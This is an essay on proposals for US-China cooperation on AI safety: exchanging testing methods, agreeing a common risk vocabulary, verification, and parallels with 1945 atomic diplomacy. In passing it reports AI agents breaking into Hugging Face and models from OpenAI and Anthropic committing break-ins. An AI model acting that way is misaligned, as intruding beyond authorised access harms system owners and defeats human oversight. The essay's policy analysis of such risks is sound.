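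MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* for Brookings in July, after both governments had confirmed that they would hold a dialogue. They wanted specialists from government agencies to meet often and compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, errors that could damage critical infrastructure, and help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They did not want a negotiation in which one side acts in exchange for a commitment from the other.

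This idea comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Under this approach, each country makes its AI systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two share some of what they learn.

Liu Chong made a similar proposal from the Chinese side in late September, shortly after Xi's visit to the White House. He directs a center for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Liu wants the two countries to develop a common language for AI risk, according to Choi Heon-kyu's report for the Korean news agency Newspim (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post story. He also wants them to keep a minimum system for managing that risk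 even if their technological competition worsens. He thinks the key is to secure a "space of trust" in which they can cooperate.

| Proposal | What the two sides would share | What they would withhold or leave off the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | How to test for extreme risks and organize attempts to make a model misbehave | Prompts that extract sensitive data, specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, and any deal on chips |
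| MacCarthy and Schonander | Methods for testing models, keeping them under control and making open models more secure | Export controls, pressure on China to stop releasing open models, and Chinese access to American models |
| Sheehan | Warnings of new threats, tests for dangerous abilities, and experience of regulation | Techniques that mainly make a model more capable, and any deal on chips |
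| Liu, in Choi's account | Common terms and criteria for judging risk | Core technology and model parameters |

Singer would share methods but not their most dangerous contents, though the two may be hard to separate. To find out whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, testers must know what a dangerous answer looks like, so someone who reads a detailed test may learn some of what it is meant to detect. Sheehan acknowledges this problem. If experts judged exchanging techniques too risky, he would have them discuss only their general approach to testing.

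Where a technique does both good and harm, Sheehan would compare the two. He thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If the risk of an accident rose in proportion to capability, the technique would still reduce it by about 23 percent, since 0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765. But this calculation covers only accidents. Armies and police forces also want models that reliably follow instructions, so the same technique could make China's government more effective at things Americans fear.

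MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to secure open models but would not press China to restrict them, although the subject matters a great deal for safety. Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold back its AI industry. Washington also encourages open models at home, so it would be asking China to accept restrictions it does not impose itself. Still, Mallaby hoped to get a limit on releasing dangerous models in exchange for chips, and talks that cover only what each government would do anyway may never reach that limit.

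Imran Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, also wants to keep accusations of model copying from dominating the talks. In July the White House technology director accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with know-how taken from Anthropic's Fable 5. Some American researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to do this, since it released K3 only fifteen days after Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable. Khalid notes that the American government published no proof, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came from OpenAI rather than a Chinese laboratory.

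Khalid wants the two governments to exchange methods and also to agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an AI system takes an action that neither ordered.

### What a common language would commit them to

Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, what behavior counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. He thinks the technology changes too quickly for fixed red lines and would adjust the response as the risk changes. By contrast, his colleague Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, proposed red lines for high-risk conduct after the same summit, along with risk warnings and notices of incidents, in an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01 (Li 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until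 the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

Liu's shared definitions would require real decisions. Two governments cannot report AI incidents to each other reliably until they agree on what an incident is. If they also agreed on the signs that should make a developer stop training, each would find it awkward to ignore those signs in its own laboratories. Liu's common language could therefore bind them more than the informal exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind.

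Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, suggests starting from existing risk categories. The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries wrote, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Using its categories would spare the two governments an argument over whose vocabulary to adopt.

Writers in both countries say that such talks do not depend on trust, and few of them follow Stimson's maxim about it. An article in China-US Focus calls strategic trust over AI unrealistic and says limited cooperation is more about a shared understanding of risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, says the talks require mutual self-interest rather than trust.

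Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, which has linked cooperation to other disputes. Wang Yi refused in 2021 to separate climate talks from the wider relationship with the United States, and Beijing later suspended them over Taiwan. In Choi's account, Liu says AI risk management should continue even if technology competition worsens, but does not mention Taiwan. Washington would need to know whether the "space of trust" would survive an arms sale to the island.

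### Who would move first

Few people propose that one country make a sacrifice on AI before the other does. Li compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain if both held back. He writes that nobody will pause alone, because each side fears losing ground in computing, military AI and industrial standards.

Companies have come closest to going first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, on its own, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This resembles Osgood's method, but the two companies are American competitors and neither made an offer to China. The Center for American Progress thought key groups might not take up Amodei's call to slow development until the American or Chinese government treated it as a priority or a real possibility.

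In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company would ask for nothing in return, but "value-aligned" is a condition much like Stimson's of July 1945. OpenAI would have to decide whether its rival's values were good enough, and it is hard to imagine an American company approving the values of a laboratory that answers to the Chinese Communist Party.

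Sharing safety methods is much more common, because researchers publish them for everyone. Britain's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, in May 2024, and Anthropic released a testing tool called Petri in 2025. A Chinese laboratory can use both without promising anything. Nobody can infer Chinese intentions from this, since a reckless laboratory could download the tools too, but they may still prevent an accident.

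Liu says that most leading American models are closed, which worries outsiders, and that their developers should go first in publishing information about risks. He also wants mature safety tools to become public goods. It is easy for Liu to propose a first step for the other side, and American companies have already taken part of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of break-ins by their own models, whereas few leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. China could respond by publishing more of its own test results.

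Anthropic had a more serious chance to move first in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software, and the company let selected organizations use it to protect their systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, this group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the model might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would not raise the subject in the talks, because Triolo is probably right that sharing it is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

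The refusal is easy to understand, since someone can use the same model to find a flaw and then exploit it. Anthropic could keep the model and tell Chinese companies only about flaws in their own products. That would still be risky, because Chinese rules have required companies since 2021 to report such flaws to the government within two days. Chinese intelligence might therefore learn of a flaw before users elsewhere could protect themselves. It would be safer to wait until a repair was ready and release it to everyone at once. That would benefit China's hospitals and banks without giving its hackers a head start.

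### If China wants only technology

Skeptics can point to the 2024 meeting in Geneva, which the Chinese side used to complain about export controls. Sheehan argues that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips. He does not think a government can make AI safe as a half-hearted concession to another government, because the work takes sustained effort and the problem keeps changing.

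To help deal with the problem, MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each side to send technical experts and senior officials with enough authority. They worried about a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven men on the Communist Party's top committee, which would make the first meeting more political. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the two sides in September, were also negotiating over trade, so either could easily have turned a safety meeting into a trade meeting.

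Even an honest exchange could give away too much. Siddiqui and McGurk's *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines whether joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements may be suitable subjects for cooperation. Verification is a sensible choice because both sides must understand a method before either will accept its results, so there is less reason to keep it secret.

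Unofficial meetings can also limit the risk, since people without access to secrets cannot reveal them. In April 2026 a group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing how people might lose control of advanced AI. Sheehan would use such meetings for less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to officials.

### What talks can do without verification

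Sheehan thinks that after enough conversation, it becomes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. Americans could then have some confidence in what Chinese officials understand, without believing that they mean well. Sheehan's argument does not require an American president to rely on a Chinese promise about what an AI laboratory does, which the president could not do because nobody can yet verify much of that work.

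This is probably a good way to detect ignorance or empty talk but a poor way to detect bad faith, because officials can fully understand a danger and still decide to run the risk. Sheehan admits that understanding does not guarantee action, and he would also assess China's interests unsentimentally. He argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume the worst and race harder. Knowing that a rival tests its models might therefore make Americans a little less hasty, provided the tests are real.

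MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by asking for no commitments. Their model is the 2024 nuclear statement, because Biden and Xi each thought it wise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons whatever the other did. Officials had to negotiate the timing of the announcement but not the policy. Bessent likewise said the Shenzhen promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

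That may be true today, while commanders distrust the machines. But if AI systems came to make good decisions faster than people can, an army that kept humans involved might lose battles to one that did not. The promise would then matter a great deal to competition, and each side would want proof that the other was keeping it. Talks without verification work best on matters where neither government is tempted to cheat, so they are a reasonable place to begin but will not be enough for a limit that puts a government at a disadvantage.

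### Whether talking has achieved anything

Dylan Welch, of an American foreign policy think tank, writes in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) that recent dealings between the United States and China have yielded little but frustration. After the Shenzhen meeting, Kuo Yu-jen, director of a research institute at a Taiwanese university, said that Beijing had achieved its goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com. He was judging all the year's summits, but the same could be true of the AI talks. Nixon had a similar fear about arms talks with Moscow.

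Welch still favors talks, because the two governments could build channels they will need when the dangers become harder to ignore. Even McGuire told a panel that dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reports. Talks have produced little so far. That does not refute these claims, which are about future benefits, but it means supporters are asking for patience without results to support their case.

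Supporters of talks without outside conditions can fairly say that the talks have survived one hard test. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over affairs, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended already faint hopes for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted the next day that Washington would tighten its chip controls and the dialogue would continue.

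Both parts of his prediction came true within a week. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks three days after Washington issued its chip rule. Thorbecke could still be right about the outcome, since it is easier to keep talking than to agree on anything.

Experts in the two countries also seem to have moved closer together. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found their results similar to his company's. MacCarthy points to a report from a committee with ties to China's internet regulator, which describes the risks in terms familiar to Western researchers. This happened while the two governments were barely talking about AI, and Chinese experts probably learned more from published research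 than from diplomats. A skeptic could argue that the talks add little to that research. But American officials cannot learn from research papers what their Chinese counterparts would do in an emergency.

### How far 1945 resembles this

Like these proposals, Stimson's plan of September 1945 set no outside conditions. But he wrote when only the United States had the bomb, and he expected the Soviets to need at least four years to make one. Under the plan, Truman would have had years to discover that Stalin was cheating, and would still have had a small stock of bombs. McGuire puts China's lag in AI at eight months, so if American laboratories stopped for that long and Chinese ones kept their present pace, the United States would lose its lead. A halt without inspectors is therefore an even worse gamble for Washington now than it was then, which helps explain why so few people propose one.

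A short lead makes it easier to share information, though. If Chinese researchers are likely to work out a testing method within months, Americans give up little by explaining it now. Acheson made much the same argument about atomic science in 1945, and his gradual exchange of information is a closer match for today's proposals than Stimson's plan. But Acheson also wanted inspection and a promise by both sides to stop developing weapons, neither of which Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander ask for. The nearest counterpart to Stimson's halt is a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published in November 2025. Unlike Stimson's plan, it includes checks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the training of powerful models and monitors AI chips.

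Private ownership also matters, because the government cannot carry out an exchange of methods without the AI companies' help. The government owned the atomic plants, and Truman could have ordered them to stop. American AI companies own their models and know most about testing them, so Singer wants officials to work closely with them while remembering that they have interests of their own. The government can still stop a company from sharing. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until officials relented.

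The case for sharing is also stronger with AI than it was with the bomb, because the dangers differ. In 1945 Americans mainly feared that Moscow would use a bomb on purpose, and better Soviet engineering would have made that threat worse. A Chinese AI system could do serious damage abroad without anyone in China intending it, so Americans are safer if Chinese engineers are good at keeping their systems under control. A closer nuclear parallel is from the early 1960s, when American officials spoke publicly about the locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. They shared the idea without waiting for a Soviet concession because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer would have threatened Americans too.

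In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe studied the attempt to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support, though that support may be tenuous and cynical. They also found that secrecy may do harm, that technical experts can matter a great deal if they understand politics, and that governments mostly improvised, with little clear strategy.

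The study covers a single failed attempt, so it can't be used to estimate how likely AI talks are to succeed. It is more useful as a warning that a plan that looks sensible may reach the other side late, weakened, and from officials who are busy with something else. Byrnes gave Vannevar Bush a week to draft an American atomic policy. Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, is also responsible for the Treasury and the tariff negotiations.
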